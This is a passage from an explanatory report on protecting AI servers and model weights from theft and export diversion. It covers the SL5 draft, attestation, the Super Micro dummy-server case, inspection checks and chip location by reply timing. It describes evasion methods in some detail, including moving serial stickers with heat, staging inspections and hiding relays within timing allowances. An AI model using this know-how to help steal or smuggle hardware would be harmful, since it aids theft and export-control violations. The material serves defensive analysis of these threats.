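It is harder to say what has changed since. In a talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, senior director of the SL5 Task Force, said that the current position is not publicly stated and that researchers' own laptops sometimes still hold weights, which would fail SL2. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which adapts the scale to research know-how, is slightly more encouraging. The measures at its lower levels are close to ordinary good practice, and RAND thinks most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. That assessment is tentative and covers know-how rather than servers.

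Individual security measures are easier to confirm than a developer's overall security level. METR found that Anthropic and OpenAI use two-person approval for access to weights, which resembles an SL3 measure. But OpenAI moved one family of models to restricted storage only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which suggests it had not kept those models there before.

The SL5 task force began in March 2025, and its main products are a technical standard and a roadmap, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

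The draft aims to make SL5 available to developers as an option by 2028 or 2029, and does not call for anyone to adopt it now. A company could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore begins with the work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chipmakers to change their designs. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but this does not mean that they endorse the contents.

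In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved with what was then available. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 building that it says developers could build today with proven technology. The two judgements are compatible because the new design is only for running finished models. Its software is fixed, it has few outside connections, and very few people may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which excludes most of a developer's daily work.

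In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who helped create the original scale, calls for a national effort to reach that level. He warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If he is right, a company that keeps the same measures will fall to a lower level, because stopping a gang that SL2 could stop in 2024 may require SL3 a few years later.

### Taking one server out of the building

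A technician stealing an eight-accelerator DGX B300 from a building that follows the SL5 draft would need a trolley, and probably an accomplice, because the server is too heavy to carry.

The draft puts every machine connected to the protected network inside a windowless enclosure modelled on the rooms where American agencies handle secret intelligence. Each entrance and exit has a mantrap, a small chamber whose two doors cannot be open at once, with sensors to detect a second person slipping through. The draft sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access, and only the top tier may enter without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues would rescreen that tier every 13 months, less often than RAND recommends for SL3, but monitor it intensively in between.

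The draft requires shielded cabinets for machines that handle the most sensitive models, to block the faint radio signals that computers give off. A thief who got inside would have to open the cabinet to reach the machine, so a lock that records whose badge opened it would make the cabinet useful against theft too.

The draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times, so he should not be alone at this point. This is probably the best single control against an insider, but it depends on the second person being honest and attentive. It would fail against three employees working together, as police suspected in the Guarulhos airport theft. American federal guidance on two-person approval, which the draft reproduces, suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair cannot plan anything together.

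When a technician unplugs a server to steal it, the server stops responding to the software that monitors the cluster. A disconnection alarm is easy to build, but a large cluster always has some machines down for ordinary reasons, so the software should compare each alarm with the list of repair jobs. If a server disconnects with no repair job open, a guard should check it. A second person should have to approve each repair job, because otherwise the technician could open one himself.

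The guard also has to arrive in time. The draft adopts the government's limits for responding to an intrusion alarm, which are five minutes where secret material is out in the open and fifteen where it is in locked containers. The thief in Reno took an entire trailer in 14 minutes.

If nobody comes, the next chance to catch him is a stock check. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how inspectors could check exported chips by comparing a random sample of serial numbers with the records. They point out that this requires a record of what should be there, and that general American export rules do not oblige companies to keep inventory logs. (Data centres approved under a special export programme must keep them and report twice a year.)

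A random sample works much better against wholesale fraud than against one thief:

chance of noticing ≈ 1 − (1 − share of servers checked)^(number missing)

In a cluster of 1,250 servers, checking a tenth of them has only a 10% chance of revealing that one is missing. If 20 are missing, the chance rises to 88%. A developer can do better than an outside inspector because its own servers can report the serial numbers of their accelerators every day. Someone should still count the servers in person from time to time, since an insider who controls the reporting software could make a missing server appear present.

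Finally, a thief has to get the hardware out of the building. Searching people and bags at the exit can find a drive or a single accelerator. RAND asks for something like this at SL3, in rooms where engineers may work freely with the weights, to stop storage devices entering or leaving. A whole server would leave through the loading bay, where staff can check its serial number against a release form signed by someone other than the technician. Once the server is on a truck, the problem becomes cargo theft, which freight companies have struggled to prevent.

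### Parts that leave with permission

An easier plan is to steal hardware that is already due to leave the building. The developer returns broken accelerators to the manufacturer or sends them for recycling, and does the same with old servers it replaces.

Suppose a developer with 10,000 accelerators replaces one in 200 each year, or 50 in total. A technician could steal eight working accelerators over the year by declaring them faulty, enough to fill a server worth about $550,000. Nobody would notice replacements rising from 50 to 58, because the number would vary by about seven either way by chance. The technician would still need a matching circuit board to run the accelerators, but a buyer might have one.

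To catch a technician who steals working accelerators by reporting them as faulty, the developer has to track each part, because counting replacements will not reveal the theft. A second technician can repeat the test that found the fault, and the developer can keep the record open until the manufacturer or recycler confirms that it has received that serial number. Accelerators that really are faulty should be tracked the same way, since one with a broken link to its neighbours may still run a small model well.

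Drives need different handling because they can hold model weights. RAND's own list covers disposal only of printed papers, but SL3 also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive government information, which requires organisations to wipe or destroy storage media before disposing of them. A developer that returns a failed drive under warranty, as it would a failed fan, relies entirely on the encryption to protect any weights on it.

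### Losing a server and losing a model

If every control fails and a thief takes a server, the developer loses an expensive computer. The thief also gets a model if the server holds one that they can still read.

A thief will get very little from the accelerators' memory. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away unless circuits refresh it many times a second. Once the power is off, the contents usually fade within seconds at normal temperatures. Chilling the memory slows the loss, and researchers have recovered data from ordinary computers that way. On an accelerator such as the H100, the memory sits in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to remove and read in another machine.

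The drives keep their contents without power, so they need encryption. The drive or the operating system scrambles everything it writes with a secret data key, and a second key encrypts the data key. Destroying the data key makes the drive unreadable at once, which also helps when disposing of the drive. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a thief will look for the key rather than guess it.

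He may find it in the same box. Many computers keep the second key in a built-in security chip, which releases it whenever the machine starts normally. This protects a drive that someone pulls out, but a thief who takes the whole server takes the key with it. The key therefore has to live somewhere else, and the server has to earn it at each start through attestation:

1. As the server starts, its security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs.
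2. A separate key server on the same site sends the machine a random number, so that an old answer will not work twice.
3. The security chip signs the number and the fingerprints with a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The key server checks that the machine is on its list and that the software is an approved version.
5. If both are right, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only that machine can decrypt.

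Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerators themselves to do this, so that a hacker who controls the rest of the server gains nothing.

Attestation shows which machine is requesting a key and what software it is running, but not where the machine is. If a stolen server still had its original software and could reach the key server over the internet, it would pass until somebody removed it from the list. The key server should therefore accept requests only from the building's internal network, and the developer still needs the stock check to detect the theft and remove the server from the list.

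Encryption protects the weights less while a server is running, because the accelerators have to decrypt them to use them. RAND's SL4 calls for confidential computing, which keeps data inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The versions available on accelerators in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks, and the SL5 draft reports the same gap two years later. An attacker with tools and time beside a running server may therefore be a greater threat to the weights than one who steals the server.

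None of this stops the stolen accelerators from working, because the thief can fit new drives and run an open-weight model. SL2 includes switching off lost devices remotely, but a thief can avoid that by never connecting the server to the developer's network.

RAND and the SL5 draft both call for the processors that handle weights to run only software that the developer has approved and signed. This might also protect the hardware, because a thief could not run another model on an accelerator that enforced the rule itself. But NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server's ordinary processor to check code, according to Thiergart and colleagues. A thief could therefore probably get round the check by moving the accelerators to a different server. Chips that need regular permission to keep working would address theft more directly.

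Weights can also be stolen without removing a server. For SL3, RAND suggests letting researchers run their own programs on the weights through a connection that returns at most 400 KB an hour. At that rate, copying a 525 GB model would take about 150 years. A pocket-sized drive could hold the same file, so stronger network controls give a thief more reason to enter the building. Carrying drives between buildings would be routine under the SL5 draft, which requires encrypted media for transfers too large for its network limits.

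### Google's record of its own chips

Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips and others in its data centres for security purposes. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) attributes this to two unnamed people with direct knowledge of Google's operations. Google did not respond to Reuters' questions.

The report does not explain how the tracking works or whether it has ever caught a thief. Google has an advantage in tracking its chips because it runs the buildings that house them and the network that connects them. NVIDIA, by contrast, has said publicly that it cannot track its products after selling them.

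Tracking of this kind would probably show Google that a chip had gone, and from which rack, but not where it went. That would still be very useful, because a company that learns of a theft within minutes can stop the truck at the gate. Police heard about the Oakland theft only after two weeks.

### The cost, and whose building it is

Guards and escorts cost little compared with the servers they protect. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes at least nine full-time staff, not counting holiday cover, while the 1,250 servers in the example above would cost nearly $690 million.

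Slower work is the larger burden. Under the SL5 draft, engineers cannot write and try out code on the machines that hold the weights, because all code there must first be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites may become impractical. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which would hurt productivity and collaboration. For a company racing its competitors, a month's delay could easily cost more than the guards. RAND's SL3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, so a developer with 5,000 employees would need 250.

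A more difficult objection is that developers cannot apply many of these controls themselves, because they rent much of their computing power, either as space in someone else's building or as machines that a cloud company owns.

| Arrangement | Who guards the doors | Who counts and repairs the servers | Who can keep the key to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own building | The developer | The developer | The developer |
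| Rented space | The landlord | The developer, or the landlord's technicians | The developer |
| Rented machines | The cloud company | The cloud company | The developer, if attestation works |

Renting servers helps at the lower levels, because a standard cloud data centre meets RAND's physical requirements for SL1 and SL2, and a small company would struggle to guard its own building as well as the data centre does. Renting becomes harder at SL3, where RAND wants the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to handle physical security, and wants machines that no other customer shares. At SL4 the hardware needs its own room, and RAND suspects that no standard cloud service could comply, though a specialised one might. The SL5 draft would have a top-tier employee escort every visiting repair technician, and a landlord with dozens of tenants may object to that.

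Contracts can fill part of the gap. Under RAND's SL3, suppliers with access to sensitive material should be as secure as the developer, and under the SL5 draft, security requirements would also apply to subcontractors. A contract can also require the landlord to report a missing server within the hour, but the developer still depends on the landlord to notice the loss.

The objection is therefore much stronger for the hardware than for the weights. A developer can rent every machine it uses and still hold the encryption keys, so someone who stole a server would not get the model. The exception is a physical attack on a running machine, which remains an unsolved problem and matters most in buildings where technicians from outside the developer can reach the machines. If accelerators are stolen from a cloud company, the loss is the cloud company's, and the developer whose model ran on them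 may never hear about the theft.

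## The Super Micro indictment: how serial numbers and inspections can be faked

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with sending restricted AI servers to China and faking the stock checks that should have exposed the shipments. The case involves diversion rather than theft, but a developer looking for a missing server would use much the same checks as those that allegedly failed, such as comparing a serial number with a list.

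### What prosecutors allege

Wally Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Steven Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. The buyer then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Such exports require an American licence, which neither the three men nor Super Micro had.

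The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. One in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in that period came from this buyer, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). The Justice Department's statement does not give the share of those servers that went to China. Its firmest figure is for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went there. That is more than three times Overhaul's estimate of the value of all AI equipment stolen in 2026.

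To hide the gap, the men allegedly set out thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers, where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. The dummies were there for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and some reappeared for a later inspection by the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker unpacking dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and packing the dummies into Super Micro boxes.

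The inspection took place in December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, write that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the local law firm. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer at the inspection, which may be the same episode.

In some accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026), the men peeled the stickers off genuine servers. The Justice Department does not say where the stickers came from. According to the department, the genuine servers had already left for China, so the men may have kept the original labels or printed new ones.

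### What the guilty plea settles

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The charges announced in March did not include obstruction. Sun will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and as of October Chang had not appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, but it is the only source for the new date.

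Sun has admitted his part in a conspiracy to send servers to China. The case against Liaw and Chang is still unproven, and the sums of money are the prosecutors' figures. Super Micro is not a defendant, and in August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### Paperwork, stickers and a count of boxes

Super Micro had paperwork naming the buyer as the user of the servers, but the buyer and the defendants supplied it, and they all wanted the sales approved. An auditor who compares an order with a shipping record and an end-user statement can find a careless mistake, but carefully forged documents will be consistent with each other.

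As the orders grew, the company's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space. During one inspection, a company auditor who should have been on site was allegedly being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. More paperwork would not have helped much, since the people answering the questions were allegedly part of the scheme.

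A serial-number sticker has a simpler weakness. Heat softens the glue, so someone can move the sticker from a real server to a dummy. A number that matches the seller's records therefore only proves that somebody had the right sticker. An inspector who correctly reads the numbers on a hundred dummies will report that all hundred servers are present.

Counting the machines by eye doesn't help either. A closed case hides the accelerators, so a replica of the right size looks convincing until someone opens it or switches it on. Silent, unlit machines would be suspicious in a data centre, but nobody expects a boxed server in a warehouse to be running. This is probably why the scheme had the buyer storing the servers rather than using them.

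### Where would the buyer have plugged them in?

The Justice Department calls the buyer only "Company-1". Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok company. Officials told Bloomberg that NVIDIA should have noticed that OBON lacked the data-centre capacity its purchases required, which they estimated at 100 megawatts. Thailand's operating AI data centres total only a few hundred megawatts, so a new one of that size would have been hard to miss.

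The officials' figure is fairly plausible. At the $550,000 quoted earlier for a DGX B300, $2.5 billion buys about 4,500 servers, which would draw 66 megawatts before cooling. Older servers cost less. In another alleged scheme, a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*. At that price, about $227,000 per server, OBON could have bought 11,000 servers, which would draw 112 megawatts at 10.2 kW each.

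NVIDIA rejects the criticism. A spokesperson said that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that owning servers helps a young company raise money and secure a building. That could explain a few months' delay between buying servers and installing them, but it is a weaker explanation for $2.5 billion of equipment, which loses value while it sits in boxes.

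Under American rules, a seller is not normally responsible for what a buyer does later unless it knew the goods would be diverted. But an order that doesn't fit the customer's needs is a red flag, and the seller must then ask questions and may not avoid learning the answers. Super Micro's staff evidently did ask, and allegedly got forged leases in reply. To check power capacity properly, the seller has to ask somebody with no stake in the sale, such as the electricity company. NVIDIA was presumably a step further from the buyer, since Super Micro sold the finished servers, but it could have called the electricity company just as easily.

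### Two other cases, and an estimate of the total

In October 2025, a Texas businessman, Alan Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid who would receive them, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million wired from China funded the scheme.

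The same investigation led to an allegation about labels that is almost the reverse of the Super Micro one. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels on genuine GPUs with those of an invented company, Sandkyan, so that the chips could be exported as generic computer parts. The man accused of directing them, Fanyue Gong, was awaiting trial when the department announced the case.

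Around the start of October 2026, authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, over servers worth more than $300 million. He allegedly gave American manufacturers false names for the end users and sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. Prosecutors say two Malaysian shipping companies paid him more than $176 million. The charges against Lui are untested, unlike the case of Hsu, who has admitted his crime.

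The best current estimate of how many chips have reached China this way is 115,000 or more, but the evidence for it is weak. According to Engadget, Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted NVIDIA chips, and Bloomberg's sources say American officials now believe that China has already smuggled in at least that many. The figure therefore began as the capacity of planned buildings, and the officials have not published their reasons for thinking that the chips to fill them exist.

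The prosecutions provide a rough cross-check. The Super Micro, Hsu and Lui cases total just under $3 billion, which would buy about 43,000 chips at the DGX B300 price (about $69,000 per chip) or 104,000 at the price in the 2023 order (about $28,000 per chip). This range overstates the three cases because it includes attempted exports and treats everything OBON bought as smuggled, but it also leaves out undetected schemes. A Financial Times investigation, cited by The Next Web, estimated that China obtained about $1 billion of advanced AI processors in three months after one tightening of the rules.

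A total of around 100,000 is therefore believable, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The payments to Hsu suggest that some Chinese buyers wanted smuggled hardware at least until spring 2025, although NVIDIA argues that progress at the Chinese chipmaker Huawei means they don't need it.

### What would have exposed the dummies?

In their September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald rate checks that the Commerce Department could introduce within about a year. A check is rated "high" if state-backed buyers, shell companies and professional brokers would all find it difficult to evade, "medium" if it has gaps that a sophisticated evader could use, and "low" if someone with moderate resources could defeat it alone. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they did not test any of the checks.

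| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the chips' owner | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | In a similar form |
| Thorough background checks on buyers | Medium | Not invasive | Yes |
| Inspection on site | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for installation only | In a similar form |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | In a similar form |
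| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | No |

The paper rates site inspections "high" even though it describes how the Super Micro defendants allegedly staged one. The rating makes sense only for stricter inspections. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to compare the credentials of everyone they meet with a list sent in advance, which might have caught the false legal assistant. Inspectors should also check stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

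Switching machines on is the most useful of these checks, although the paper doesn't rate it separately. A dummy can't start, and a working accelerator can also identify itself by attestation, using a key that can't be peeled off and moved to another machine like a serial number label. Inspectors can test just a sample, as long as they choose the machines themselves.

If only a fifth of the servers had been replaced with dummies, roughly the ratio of $510 million to $2.5 billion, testing ten at random would still give an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one dummy. If nearly all had been replaced, the first test would probably find one.

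The test is awkward in a warehouse, which may not have the electricity to run even one large server. The inspector might have to take the chosen machines to a data centre and keep them in sight on the way. A dummy could also pass the test if it contained a small computer that forwarded the attestation request over a network to the real chip in China and returned a valid signature. So the inspector should disconnect the machine from every network before testing it, and open the case to check that it contains accelerators.

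### Watching by video

Inspecting by video saves the cost of travel. One method uses fixed cameras that watch the chips continuously. Each camera signs its footage with a key stored in its hardware, and another camera watches it so that nobody can tamper with it unseen. Nuclear inspectors already use sealed cameras in a similar way. Another method is a walkthrough, in which a staff member carries a camera around while a remote auditor tells them what to film.

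Avellar and Grunewald worry most about AI-generated video of a building full of servers that don't exist. They propose that the auditor make requests nobody could prepare for, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. Dummy servers pose a different problem because they are physically in the room, so even genuine live footage shows what looks like a server. To detect one, the auditor would have to insist on seeing inside the case or seeing the machine run, while relying on a camera operator who works for the company under suspicion.

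Unlike scheduled visits, fixed cameras also record what happens before an inspector arrives. The surveillance footage that prosecutors released in this case shows the dummies being prepared, while an inspector who arrived afterwards would have seen only neat boxes. But somebody independent has to watch the recordings, or at least keep them where the owner can't delete them.

### Asking for a chip back

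Under a random return request, the owner would send chips to inspectors instead of hosting an inspection. The Commerce Department would choose a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chips and return them. An owner who failed to produce a chip, or produced it late, could expect an investigation.

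This is less disruptive than it sounds, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. The department could also lend the owner a spare chip while the original was away.

Random returns would have been difficult for OBON, because the same arithmetic applies as for switching on a sample of machines. The paper's "high" rating still seems a little generous. A flight from Hong Kong to Bangkok takes about three hours, so a well-organised smuggler might retrieve one or two chips from southern China before the deadline. Requiring the owner to use a large courier company, as the paper suggests, would help to show where the parcel was sent from, but not where the chip had been earlier that day. A request for 20 chips at once would be harder to cheat, especially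 if the chips were spread across several Chinese data centres.

The embassy staff also need to be able to tell whether a chip matches its label. An owner could send a replica with the right serial number, or put the label of a missing chip on one he still has. Staff could detect both tricks by powering up the chip and checking its electronic identity, but that requires equipment and training that a trade office is unlikely to have. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

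Inspections also require a list of serial numbers to choose from. The paper proposes a central registry of chips and their owners, which it again does not rate separately. A registry could reveal contradictions, such as two companies reporting the same chip. But it would contain whatever the owners reported, so it would have listed the Super Micro servers as being in Thailand until somebody went to check. It would also miss many resales abroad unless foreign governments helped.

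Who carries out these checks matters as much as their quality. The Commerce Department's enforcement bureau has few staff for the number of chips it must track, so Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the work to exporters and to outside auditors approved by the bureau. No scheme for approving auditors exists yet, but after the allegations about the "friendly" auditor, an obvious rule would be to bar the buyer and the seller's sales staff from choosing the auditor.

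The paper also gives a "high" rating to timing a chip's replies over a network, but this method works only on chips that are installed and connected, so it would not have exposed boxes in a warehouse.

### When the chips are stolen instead

Super Micro had sold the servers, knew the customer's name and had records of every order, yet its compliance staff lost track of them. The people best placed to report the problem were allegedly the ones hiding the servers. By contrast, the victim of a theft wants the hardware back, and so has good reason to give its serial numbers to the police and to other companies.

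But most of the checks above depend on a buyer who has something to lose. A thief won't answer a return request or arrange a video tour, and an inspector can't visit an unknown address. A registry would still help if it marked stolen chips as police databases mark stolen cars. The stickers would have limited use, since the alleged Sandkyan relabelling shows how quickly a chip can lose its printed identity. Owners should therefore record each chip's electronic identity before any go missing, so that anyone who later tests a stolen chip can recognise it whatever its label says.

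Manufacturers are well placed to do that testing. NVIDIA says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and it could compare every chip that arrives for repair with a list of stolen ones. This would catch only thieves and buyers who ask for help, and would miss someone who runs an open-weight model on a stolen server and throws away the parts that break.

Dummies like these could also hide thefts from a developer's own buildings. A technician who replaced a working server with an empty case would still set off a disconnection alarm, but spare servers in a storeroom and old ones waiting for disposal have no such protection. An insider could leave a replica there, or just a sealed box of the right weight, and it might pass every stock check for months. In a building that already has power and technicians, the developer can easily test for this by opening a few boxes at random,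 plugging the servers in and seeing whether they start.

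## Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

The time a networked chip takes to reply to a message can provide evidence of its location without a visit from an inspector. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to the computer that sent the message.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested that regulators could use location checks to find "stolen or missing chips". Most later work has been about smuggling, which is an easier problem for this method because a government can require the owner of an exported chip to prove where it is. A thief has every reason to stop a stolen chip from replying.

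### From a reply time to a distance

The check needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. It adds a clock to attestation, the signed reply by which a chip proves its identity:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it.
3. The chip sends the signed number back.
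4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

Since the signal has to travel there and back in the measured time, the chip can be no further away than this:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so a chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 800 km away and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in empty space instead, because radio signals travel through air at almost that speed. This would raise the limit to about 1,200 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

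A second landmark can narrow the area. If the same chip answered a landmark in Jakarta within 6 milliseconds, it would have to be within 600 km of Jakarta by fibre, so it could not be in Singapore.

A slow reply, however, doesn't show that a chip is far away, because its holder can add a delay or send the traffic by a roundabout route. An export official can respond by investigating any chip whose replies don't confirm that it is in the right place. The victim of a theft has a harder task, because only a quick reply to a landmark near the thief would reveal where the chip has gone.

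The system would be fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald, using estimates from the IAPS paper, put the cost of developing the firmware (low-level software built into the chip) at under $1 million and the cost of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The cargo stolen in Oakland was worth $11.4 million, enough to run the landmarks for between 11 months and four and a half years. The firmware is cheap because the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

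*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared several ways of locating chips and preferred timing checks backed up by physical inspections. But it called the price "feasible but non-trivial" and warned that the method's shortcomings had received too little attention.

### Fleet Intelligence

Researchers have tried the method on NVIDIA's H100, though Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as "rudimentary". NVIDIA then developed its own version. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their accelerators across several data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

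NVIDIA's location feature estimates a chip's position from delays in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA planned to introduce the feature on its Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support two older generations, including the H100's, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Infobae reports that NVIDIA told Reuters Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. Tim Fist, a former engineer, expected timing checks in general to give the same country-level precision, according to TechSpot.

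Each of NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators leaves the factory with a built-in digital certificate. While a server runs, the Fleet Intelligence software collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay. It sends these readings, signed with the accelerator's certificate, to NVIDIA's attestation server. This description comes from CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese summary of a report in The Register.

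When a landmark times replies with its own clock, the measurement doesn't rely on the honesty of anyone at the other end. If software on the customer's server does the timing instead, somebody who controls that server might be able to supply a false figure, and the signature would only prove which chip had signed it.

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional product. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would make it mandatory for some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI, so that American export officials could audit their chips. NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) describes the requirement more broadly, as covering AI cloud providers outside the United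 States that rent out NVIDIA's chips.

The software already covers more than 100,000 accelerators, but smugglers may have moved more than that. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, about four times the figure from Bloomberg's sources. Smuggled chips presumably do not report to NVIDIA.

The industry's reported statements conflict on whether location checks can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called proposed requirements for them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who used to design chips, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. The CAIS Action Fund, which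 campaigns for the checks, quotes NVIDIA as calling them "technically feasible to develop".

Both sides may be right, because they could have different tests in mind. NVIDIA seems well able to tell which country a chip is in when its owner cooperates, but nobody has publicly shown that the method works on a large scale against owners who are trying to defeat it.

### Why variation in honest replies helps a cheat

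In the Singapore example, the whole 8 milliseconds could be travel time. A real reply also passes through the server's operating system, its network card and a series of routers, any of which may be busy. The landmark must accept the slowest reply reasonably likely from a chip that is where its owner says it is, or it will keep raising false alarms.

A cheat can use that allowance to run a relay. He keeps a network connection in the approved country, forwards each challenge along a fibre to a chip somewhere else, and sends the signed answer back the same way. The signature is genuine, so only the extra delay can expose him. The longest relay he can hide is roughly:

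hidden distance = signal speed in fibre × (cut-off time − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

If the landmark accepts replies for up to 30 milliseconds but a fast honest reply takes 10, the cheat has 20 milliseconds to spare, enough for a 2,000 km relay. The danger comes from this difference between fast and slow replies. A constant delay does no harm, because the verifier can measure it and allow for it.

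A cheat can gain more time by using a better connection than an honest owner would. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so a direct private fibre can save several milliseconds, which allows the chip to be farther away without lengthening the delay. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near countries where diversion is likely. They also warn that anyone who gains control of a landmark could falsify its measurements without a relay.

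### A mobile radio beside the accelerator

One way to reduce the variation is to keep the server's software out of the exchange. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes sealing a small 5G radio into the same package as the accelerator. The chip would answer through a private mobile base station at the data centre, run by a phone company so that the chip's owner could not interfere with it.

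Ordinary 5G is poorly suited to locating a chip by the delay of its replies. In the simulated version, the network lets a device transmit only once every 10 milliseconds. The chip has to wait for its turn, request permission to send and then wait again. A relayed reply can therefore go out in the same transmission slot as a direct one. A relay of 750 km added less than a millisecond to the typical round trip, even though the fibre alone accounted for 7.5 milliseconds.

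5G CATS would use a low-latency service designed for jobs such as remote surgery. In the simulation, this service gives the chip a chance to transmit every 1.25 milliseconds. The researchers simulated 20 base stations of each type and ran 1,000 checks on each.

| | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Typical round trip (median) | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
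| Cut-off that 99.9% of honest replies meet | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Spread between fastest reply and cut-off | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Hidden distance from the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length from which every reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

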